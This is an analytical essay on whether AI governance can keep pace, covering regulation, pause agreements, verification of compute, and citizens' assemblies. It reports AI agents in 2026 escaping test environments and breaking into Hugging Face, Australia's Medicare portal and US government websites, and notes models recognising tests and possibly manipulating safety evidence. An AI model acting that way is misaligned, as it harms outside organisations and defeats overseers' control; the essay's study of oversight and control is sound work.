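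Regulators then have to hire people who understand the systems. The Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 staff, and the Commission did not appoint the Act's 60-member scientific panel until June 2026, 22 months after the Act entered into force. In the United States, politics as well as a shortage of staff has weakened the government's expertise. Kornbluh (2026) points out in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the federal government's AI testing centre has been renamed twice and is still part of the Commerce Department.

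Litigation can settle what a law means, but usually only after harm has occurred. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, expects "a lot of confusing case law" on AI agents, partly because criminal statutes traditionally require proof of human intent. He told senators to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for serious harm even if nobody can prove it was careless (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Such a rule would still work as agents become more capable because it does not depend on what they can do. But it would not help a victim whose loss is larger than the company can pay.

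### After the agents left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, Hugging Face had reported an intrusion by an autonomous agent the week before, without knowing whose it was. Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked three organisations. The table shows the number of days from OpenAI's disclosure to each official response.

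| Official response | Date | Days |
|---|---|---|
| House cybersecurity panel asks OpenAI for a briefing | 3 August 2026 | 13 |
| Press reports Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry | 10 September | 51 |
| Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | 30 September | 71 |
| Press reports the EU's requests for information | 14 October | 85 |
| EU opens formal investigations | December or January, if at all | 138 or more |

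The first steps were fairly quick. Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI's AI agent security breach* (2026) reported the House request within two weeks, and *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported Hawley's inquiry just over five weeks later. Even if horizons double every four months, they grow by only about half in the 71 days before the hearing. A greater problem than speed is that none of these steps limited what the companies could do.

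At the Senate hearing, Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called the incidents "warning shots". But senators disagreed about whether tighter rules would help China. Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if America did, while Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let AI agents operate freely. After the breach, Representative Ted Lieu filed a bill to require a kill switch but could not find enough support. In the White House accord of late September, companies made only voluntary commitments.

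Officials also depended on the companies for information. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to testify, according to Hawley. Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents never become public. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, first examined documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily. It found these insufficient and then sent formal requests, according to the Euronews account in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

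The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's annual sales. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

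It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. America had a similar gap. In June 2026 President Trump had ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before their public release, but one of the models that entered Hugging Face was still unreleased. Both governments had tied their rules largely to public release, so passing the same kind of rules sooner would not have closed the gap.

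### After the cryptographic findings

After AI companies privately reported new weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American government bodies said in a joint warning on 2 December 2026 that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers. It also told them to find and remove several methods not approved for government use, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. By the next day, British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies had joined the call, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

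Three countries issued coordinated advice about a day after the first public warning. The government had longer to prepare because the companies had told it privately beforehand.

The agencies could act quickly because most of the work was already done. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began looking for quantum-resistant algorithms in 2016 and published its first finished standards in August 2024. The NSA set out its own migration plan in 2022 and issued its warning a month before an existing deadline of 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The preparation took longer than the EU AI Act did, but it began before anyone urgently needed the result. The agencies also had a replacement ready to recommend and authority over the networks, and they did not have to restrict a powerful industry.

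Advice is also much easier to issue than to carry out, since replacing the encryption in old equipment can take years. Meanwhile, adversaries are collecting encrypted data to unlock later, according to the NSA warning described in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). Later upgrades cannot protect the data they already have.

Otto stresses "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one algorithm with another without rebuilding the whole system. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep technology easy to change. A benefits office could likewise prepare for faults in its AI model, before knowing what they would be, by making sure it could replace the model or work without one for a month.

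### The case for reacting

Some people think government is usually right to be slow and reactive. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the American government's AI Action Plan, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to the public's impulses. Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90% and does not think the risks are negligible, but he worries that early rules will commit society to a bad path.

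Ball gives the example of open models, which anyone can download and run. They might prevent a few companies from gaining excessive power, in which case rules that discourage them would do lasting damage, or they might be too dangerous to allow. Ball says nobody knows enough to choose. He makes a similar point about models that keep learning after release. The rules need little change if developers achieve this by letting a model read much more text at once, but a model that rewrites itself as it learns poses quite different risks.

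Ball accepts early action where both the threat and the remedy are well defined. He gave post-quantum cryptography as an example a year before the findings of December 2026. He also changed his mind about legislation in response to new evidence. He moderately opposed the final version of SB 1047, but within about a month of its last amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, which convinced him that serious risks were closer. He later supported SB 53, and notes that no catastrophe occurred in the meantime that SB 1047 would have prevented.

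The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that a government that waits until the last minute may miss the deadline, and that early rules give officials something to learn from. The SB 1047 example supports both Ball and Wiblin. California got a better law by waiting, and nothing terrible happened. But Ball changed his mind within weeks, while the law he came to support took effect more than a year later. Anyone who wants to regulate at the last possible moment has to start early enough for the law to take effect by the time society needs it, and that date is uncertain.

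A simple inequality shows what they disagree about. Let *q* be the probability that a rule written now turns out to be wrong, and *W* the cost of being stuck with it. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the monthly harm if it is, and *L* the number of months a government takes to respond once it sees the harm. If a right rule prevents the harm, and a government that waits gets the rule right, acting early is better when

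(1 − *q*)·*p·H·L* > *q·W*

Suppose *q* is 50%, *p* is 20%, *H* is 1, *L* is 24 and *W* is 6. The left side is then 2.4 and the right side is 3, so the government should wait. Ball thinks *q* is high for ambitious rules. Kornbluh argues that the emergency has already arrived, and would put *p* and *H* much higher. Each of the three usual remedies changes a different term.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, which should reduce the harm from a bad rule. If the clause halved *W* in the example from 6 to 3, the right side would fall to 1.5 and acting early would become worthwhile.

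Legislators often renew temporary laws that they meant to reconsider. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept extending the other two, with some changes, until they lapsed in 2020. By then agencies had organised their work around these powers, as one would expect from Collingridge's dilemma.

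An AI law with a sunset clause might lapse too easily. Opponents would not need a majority to repeal it because they could block its renewal, and Congress has struggled to hold even a first vote on AI safety. A two-year sunset would also be too long to keep the rules current, since the length of tasks AI can complete would grow 11-fold in that time if it doubled every seven months. California's SB 53 instead requires a state department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, and the law stays in force if legislators do nothing. This approach seems better suited to protections that people rely on, such as appeals.

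### Delegated rule-making

Legislators can also shorten *L* by settling the aims of a law and letting a regulator fill in the details. If the government in the example could respond in six months instead of 24, the left side would fall from 2.4 to 0.6, which would make waiting much safer. Delegated rule-making is therefore the remedy that best fits Ball's position.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can change that threshold, and Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, or six if they ask for an extension. This power matters because Ball expects such computing thresholds to become outdated.

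Delegating powers to regulators seems to save time, since the SEC acted far faster after the 2010 flash crash than Congress did after the 737 MAX crashes. But the FAA also had extensive powers and lacked the staff to use them well. Courts can also undo the time savings, because since 2024 American judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress would therefore have to spell out the powers it grants.

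Delegating to officials suits technical details better than political choices. Officials can sensibly revise a computing threshold, but elected representatives should settle whether an AI system may decide to take a child into care, even if they are slow to do so.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator relaxes some rules so that companies can test a product under supervision. Britain's financial regulator opened an early one in 2016, and the EU AI Act requires every member state to provide at least one for AI. Sandboxes reduce *q*, because officials see how a system works before they write permanent rules. If *q* fell from 50% to 30% in the example, the left side would rise to 3.4 and the right side would fall to 1.8, so acting early would be better.

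Utah's prescribing pilots are sandboxes of this kind, and they began to produce evidence within months. But the office that judges the pilots also has a reason to want them to succeed. Reviewers can also learn little about rare errors from a few hundred cases.

Testing the most capable agents can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents harmed outside organisations during evaluations, before any regulator had approved a product. A sandbox for such systems would need rules on containment, incident reporting and liability from the first day, so at least those rules have to be written before the sandbox can provide evidence.

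## Whether firms and states can coordinate to gain time

Even if laws arrive too late, institutions could gain time to prepare if the companies and governments that compete over AI agreed to slow down together. To spare everyone from delegating decisions early, the agreement needs a trigger that all parties can recognise, so that they slow down at the same time. The parties also need a way to check each other's compliance, and any party that breaks the agreement has to lose more than it gains. Institutions then have to use the time well, for example by training reviewers and setting up appeals, or they will face the same problem a year later.

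The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how likely the cheating is to be discovered. Suppose a company gains 1 unit by secretly carrying on while its rivals stop, as in the delegation game. If inspectors would catch it with probability *d*, a penalty *F* deters it only when *d·F* > 1. The penalty must exceed 2 units if inspectors catch half of all cheating, and 20 if they catch a twentieth. A government can fine a company heavily or close it, but nobody can do that to the United States or China. Agreements between great powers therefore depend much more on detection.

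A pause of a few months would also achieve little by itself. Even California's SB 53 took a year from introduction to effect.

### Anthropic's threshold

One possible trigger is a threshold in a company's own safety policy. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

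Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose a company normally triples the computing power it uses each year and also uses it three times as efficiently. Its effective computing power then grows 9-fold a year. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, judging by its general pace and the models it expected to build rather than the ones it already had. In the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company said that the model itself probably had not. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. Zinner also defends using forecasts, arguing that by the time benchmarks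 reveal faster progress, the research that caused it is over, so a company that waits for benchmarks will act late.

But forecasts are hard for anyone else to check. According to Zinner, METR's assessment lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions. Even past progress is open to dispute. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated from the private version that it was 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Competitors can hardly treat a threshold as a signal to stop if people with access to the data can't agree on whether a company has crossed it.

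Anthropic's policy does not require it to pause when it crosses the threshold, but does commit it to ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment and reports on its progress. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for threats from staff or other AI systems. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic had already met one of its goals for this stage, an automated method of finding ways around its safeguards, on 6 October.

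Little else had visibly changed by early December. Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement of the decision, and according to the filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". The July version of the policy was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. That version requires the next regular risk report by February 2027, and a full external review if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its decision on expectations and named no model, so it is unclear whether the review requirement applies yet.

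Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In the current version, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the revision, acknowledges that people easily got the impression that Anthropic would pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

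The industry-wide recommendations are demanding. One would require a developer to make a strong case that no insider, including its chief executive, could misuse its systems to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to follow them in some situations where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This is reasonable for a company that would cooperate if others did, but the promise has little effect until the companies can check one another's compliance.

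### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. It recommends four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most capable models, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

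1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, and stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

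The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the administration agreed on several. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and "aim" to convene the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. If the companies meet these deadlines, they will have auditors about three months after signing the accord, whereas Illinois law will not require independent audits until 2028.

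Critics say the accord leaves companies to police themselves. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the audit reports go to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives them or can punish a company. The accord does require an outside auditor, but each company hires its own and decides what to do about the findings.

Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, and more than half of that was for work other than auditing. In 2002 Congress responded by creating a public body to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Those companies also publish their auditors' opinions for investors. The accord does not provide for inspection by a public body or for publication.

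OpenAI's record shows why outsiders need to see such reports. According to Görgen, the company learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. It also did not notice that its agents had accessed websites of two American government bodies until researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found out. An auditor might help OpenAI notice such intrusions sooner, but if the auditor reports only to the board, the victims still have to wait for the company to tell them.

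Trump has proposed a 10-person board for further oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), though Görgen notes that the board has no defined members, timetable or powers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body since July and hope to launch it by early 2027. Such a body could define a common trigger, but its members would be writing their own rules.

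The accord does not ask any company to slow down. Its main value for a later agreement is that auditors who already know a company's systems could help confirm that it had stopped a particular kind of work.

### Proposals for a coordinated slowdown

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer should pause certain work and notify other developers, which would pause related work too. They would resume only after analysing the danger and putting adequate precautions in place. The pause could be voluntary, contractual or legally required, and a single auditor could test every company's models. The scheme makes sense if the tests are reliable, but tests have become less informative as models learn to recognise them.

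By the summer of 2026, senior people at all three leading American laboratories supported having the option to slow AI development. Anthropic made the most detailed proposal. In June it said that the world should be able to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, so that alignment research and "societal structures" could keep up (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's conditions for a pause were that several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop under the same circumstances, and that each be able to verify that the others had stopped.

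OpenAI had argued for a different approach in a report the day before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by late July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January that he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined it. He has since backed building the ability to slow down together. None of the three companies has promised to slow down at a particular date or threshold.

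More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that July called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, according to Fortune (2026). They asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown now, which probably made it easier for people who disagree about the danger to sign.

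There is reason to doubt how firmly the companies would support a real slowdown. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share sale days before it proposed the pause. The timing alone is weak evidence, since investors who are paying for growth would not normally welcome a pause. The filing's contents are better evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a statement that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems begin to improve themselves. A company that believes this would have a lot to lose by stopping if a competitor might not.

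*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might also prevent American companies from agreeing to a pause, as competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they produce. Good intentions are a weak defence, because the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding in 1978 and refused to consider the argument that competition would make buildings less safe. But companies may lawfully ask the government to impose the same limit on all of them, and Congress could exempt a safety agreement from antitrust law.

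AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats pacing as government control over when developers in a jurisdiction may build systems above a set level of capability. A domestic rule would solve much of the coordination problem among American companies, since one regulator could inspect and penalise them all. But if those companies were six months ahead of their Chinese competitors, they could delay by only about six months before losing the lead. A longer slowdown would need China's agreement.

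### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026, but most of their reported agreements come from one side's account. After the September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). Claims about the November summit come from *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) and a December Voice of America report on human control of military AI.

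| Summit | Reported commitment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | American announcement |
| November | Some "joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks, without details |
| November | AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November | People must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but no written statement |

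The commitment on military decisions would be the most important of these if it were binding. But without a text, the two governments may interpret it differently. One could require a person to approve every attack, while the other could let a weapon search for targets by itself within an area chosen by a commander. Neither could then show that the other had broken the commitment.

The incident channel is more modest but more likely to work. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese network during a test, American officials could use the channel to explain before China treated the intrusion as an attack. Both sides benefit from avoiding such a mistake, so neither has to trust the other much. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link between their leaders in 1963 for similar reasons, long before they agreed to inspect each other's missiles.

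None of these commitments limits how quickly either country develops or adopts AI. A treaty that did so could take years to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on medium-range missiles in 1981, broke them off for more than a year, and signed a treaty in 1987. If AI time horizons doubled every seven months, they would grow more than 1,000-fold over six years.

### Checking compliance

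Two earlier arms agreements show the value of inspections. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no provision for them, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. The 1987 missile treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's bases and station inspectors outside a missile factory, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

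Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on chips, because computer code is easier to hide. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which come from very few manufacturers. A cluster of 100,000 chips might draw around 150 megawatts, about as much as 120,000 American homes, and would be hard to hide from satellites or keep out of electricity records.

Inspectors who know where the chips are must also find out what the chips are being used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a record of the model it is training. The owner would keep an account of the whole training run, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips against it. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 20,000 of them, or 2%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 150 chips,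 their chance of missing the run is 0.98^150, or about 5%. If the run used 2,000 chips, they would have to examine about 1,500 to have the same chance of missing it.

This calculation assumes that the chips keep accurate records and that inspectors know about all of them. Inspectors cannot learn about a warehouse of smuggled chips by sampling declared ones. A country would therefore also have to account for chips from the factory onwards, including those sold before the agreement.

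Better algorithms would make cheating easier over time. If training became three times as efficient every year, as in the example from Anthropic's policy, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection.

A slowdown in automated AI research would be even harder to verify. A company can use the same chips to run research agents or to serve customers, so counting chips would not be enough. Inspectors would have to know what the agents were working on, which is what companies most want to keep secret. Researchers have suggested sealed computers that analyse the records without revealing them, and cryptographic proofs that a company followed the rules. No rival states have yet relied on either to verify an agreement about AI.

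Inspectors could also interview staff and protect those who report violations. A large project needs many skilled people, and some of them may object to breaking an agreement they wanted. But this safeguard works better in countries where employees can speak out safely, and it weakens as AI systems replace them.

### AI systems as enforcers

Kokotajlo suggests in *Types of Handoff to AIs* that AI systems could enforce agreements that people can't be relied on to keep. The United States and China might both want to promise to respect each other's sovereignty forever, because the alternative is an arms race in robots, weapons of mass destruction and persuasion. A future leader could break that promise, but a suitably trained AI system might not. For example, both countries could let such a system control their largest data centres and shut down any used to break the rules.

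However, a system strong enough to hold two superpowers to an agreement could also do them grave harm. Kokotajlo accepts this, and presents enforcement as a reason for a trust handoff when the AI systems are probably aligned. An agreement meant to gain time before delegating would therefore begin with a very large delegation. Since the agreement is supposed to last forever, neither country could later take the power back, and any mistake in the original terms would be permanent.

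Each government would also have to trust a system that the other might have tampered with. Developers can't yet prove that a model contains no hidden loyalty or instruction. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post argues that people can't be trusted with weapons of mass destruction in the long run either. That may be a good reason to consider AI enforcement eventually, but it doesn't make today's systems trustworthy enough.

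A narrower job for AI would be much safer. An AI inspector could read a company's records, report only whether the company broke the rules, and then delete what it read. People would still decide how to respond. This might protect trade secrets better than a human inspector, who remembers what she has seen. But Anthropic's policy warns that once AI systems do much of the research, they may be able to manipulate the evidence about their own safety. An inspector built on the same model as the systems it checks might also share their errors, so people would have to test whether it catches violations they have planted.

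### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists paused some of their own research in the 1970s. They had just learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, and some feared this might create a dangerous germ. In July 1974, 11 scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter in which they asked colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other used DNA from viruses that cause cancer or infect animals.

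In February 1975, about 140 scientists and several lawyers met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the postponed work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. Risky experiments would need secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They judged a few experiments too dangerous to do at all. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

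The pause had most of what an agreement to gain time needs. The letter named the experiments to stop, so everyone had the same rule. Biologists in this small field could often tell what their colleagues were doing, and anyone who ignored the guidelines risked losing NIH funding. Scientists used the time to work on safer bacteria, which took over a year to produce, and the NIH turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed rules. It relaxed many of those rules over the following years, as evidence accumulated that the experiments were less dangerous than feared.

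AI developers share some of these conditions but lack the ones that made the pause cheap and easy to check.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers raised the alarm themselves | Yes | Yes |
| A small number of groups at the frontier | Yes | Yes |
| A clear list of work to stop | Yes | No agreed list |
| Little money at stake | Yes, the industry barely existed | No |
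| Public funders who could enforce rules | Yes | No, companies mostly fund themselves |
| A known way to do the work more safely | In outline | Only partly |

Money may be the most important difference between AI today and recombinant DNA research in 1974, when Paul Berg asked his colleagues to postpone some experiments. Very few people had invested in those experiments, since Genentech, one of the first companies to use the new methods, was not founded until 1976. AI companies already have investors and customers, and they have data centres to pay for.

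Military rivalry also limited what the biologists could achieve. While scientists in many countries observed the pause, the Soviet Union set up its secret programme to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons. The scientists' agreement could not have prevented this, because it relied on openness and on funders who had no influence over a foreign army. A pause among American AI companies would have the same weakness.

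The organisers of Asilomar made agreement easier by keeping biological warfare and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. They asked only how to do the experiments safely, a question the scientists there were well qualified to answer. AI developers could probably reach a similar agreement on how to contain an agent during a test, but they have no special authority to settle which decisions society should delegate.

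## Whether the public can deliberate in time, and whether AI can help

Decisions about what to delegate to AI affect many people, such as claimants and patients, who have no influence over the companies or agencies involved. A poll can record what these people think now, often about a question they have never considered. A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot to reflect the population, reaches a judgement after hearing evidence and discussing it. In a binding vote, the public gives or withholds its consent.

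A citizens' assembly and the wider electorate can reach different conclusions. In 2021 an Irish citizens' assembly recommended changing what the constitution says about families and care. The government put amendments on both subjects to a referendum in March 2024, with weaker wording on care than the assembly wanted. About 68% of voters rejected the family amendment and 74% rejected the care amendment. Neither a poll nor an assembly's support can therefore replace voters' consent, and a poll can't replace an assembly either.

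### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said so, while 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans chose "too quickly". About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share who said "too quickly" in February at 63%, although Pew also let people answer "not sure", which 16% did.

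Opinion about AI making decisions depends much more on the question. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found very little support for AI deciding alone. But The Washington Times (2025) reported on a poll for the Heartland Institute, a free-market advocacy group, in which 41% of young voters said they would let AI control most public policy. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public input into AI, asked people in 69 countries how they wanted their communities to make decisions.

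| Poll | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers, July 2026 | 5,154 US adults, online quota sample | Should AI make the final decision on parole, loans, hiring and similar matters? | Under 10% yes for each; 45–54% would not use AI at all |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 1,397 US adults, random sample | If AI were proven more accurate than people at reading medical scans, whom would you rely on? | 81% both, 14% a person alone, 3% AI alone |
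| Heartland, late 2025 | 1,496 likely US voters aged 18–39 | If AI keeps improving, should it replace most lawmakers in deciding most public policy? | 41% yes |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 1,103 people, mostly under 35, not representative | How would you most like community decisions handled? | 49.7% decide themselves with AI's help; 3.7% let AI decide |

Age alone can't explain the gap between 41% and 3.7%, since both samples were young. The Heartland question asked people to accept or reject one proposal and to assume that AI would keep improving, while the Collective Intelligence Project offered alternatives. In the latter survey, which was international, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. Many people evidently think AI might decide better but still want to decide for themselves. Only 8.4% wanted another person to decide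 for them, so part of the resistance is to letting anyone else decide.

Polls are also a poor guide to which decisions to delegate. When Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48%, about what guessing would produce. Someone who doesn't yet understand what an AI system does may still be sure she wants a person to hear her parole case, but she would need to know more to say whether the system should prepare the file.

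### How long deliberation takes

Ireland's abortion referendum is the best-known case of a citizens' assembly leading to a binding vote. The assembly had 99 members and a judge as its chair.

| Stage | Date | Months after parliament's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament agrees to set up the assembly | July 2016 | 0 |
| Assembly first meets | October 2016 | 3 |
| Assembly votes on abortion | April 2017 | 9 |
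| Parliamentary committee reports | December 2017 | 17 |
| Referendum | May 2018 | 22 |
| Services begin under the new law | January 2019 | 30 |

In the assembly, 64% of members voted to allow abortion for any reason. In the referendum, 66% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban.

Members spent only five weekends on the subject, between November and April. The rest of the 22 months between parliament's decision and the referendum went on recruitment, the parliamentary committee, drafting and the campaign. Even if AI had let the members finish in their first weekend, the referendum could have come only about five months sooner, 17 months after the decision.

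At the Irish pace, an assembly on AI that a parliament approved in January 2027 would reach its judgement that October, and a referendum would follow in November 2028. Under the faster of the earlier extrapolations, that is also roughly when AI systems would reach 99% reliability on tasks that take a working day. An assembly could therefore advise legislators in time, but a referendum might come too late to affect the first large delegations of decisions to AI.

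Deliberation can also take far longer. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a 20-year process in which American patients, doctors and advocates revised the formula that allocates donated kidneys. Critics had asked whether the old formula was unfair to the elderly and ignored medical urgency. Many rounds of public consultation produced a new formula that weighed ten factors, and both doctors and patient groups praised it.

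The kidney case is close to delegation because the public helped write an algorithm's mandate. But no society could hold such a consultation for every system an agency wants to use. An assembly would have to set general rules and leave agencies to apply them. For example, a rule might allow AI to calculate a family's income but not to decide to take a child into care.

### Assemblies on AI

In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, it convened 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss AI. EU negotiators had already reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could influence only later policy.

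In November 2025 a Swiss university centre assembled 40 citizens, who made 20 proposals. These appeared three months later in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), together with a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. The short timetable came with less precision. A random group of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the Irish assembly, so a vote of 24 to 16 would be weak evidence of what the whole population would conclude if it deliberated. Because a university ran the Swiss assembly, its effect on policy depends on whether any government takes up the proposals.

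Ireland has been slow to use its own method, the citizens' assembly, for AI. In December 2025 a parliamentary committee recommended one as part of a list of 85 recommendations, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee recommended one again in June 2026, and its vice chair, James Geoghegan, called on the government to act (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

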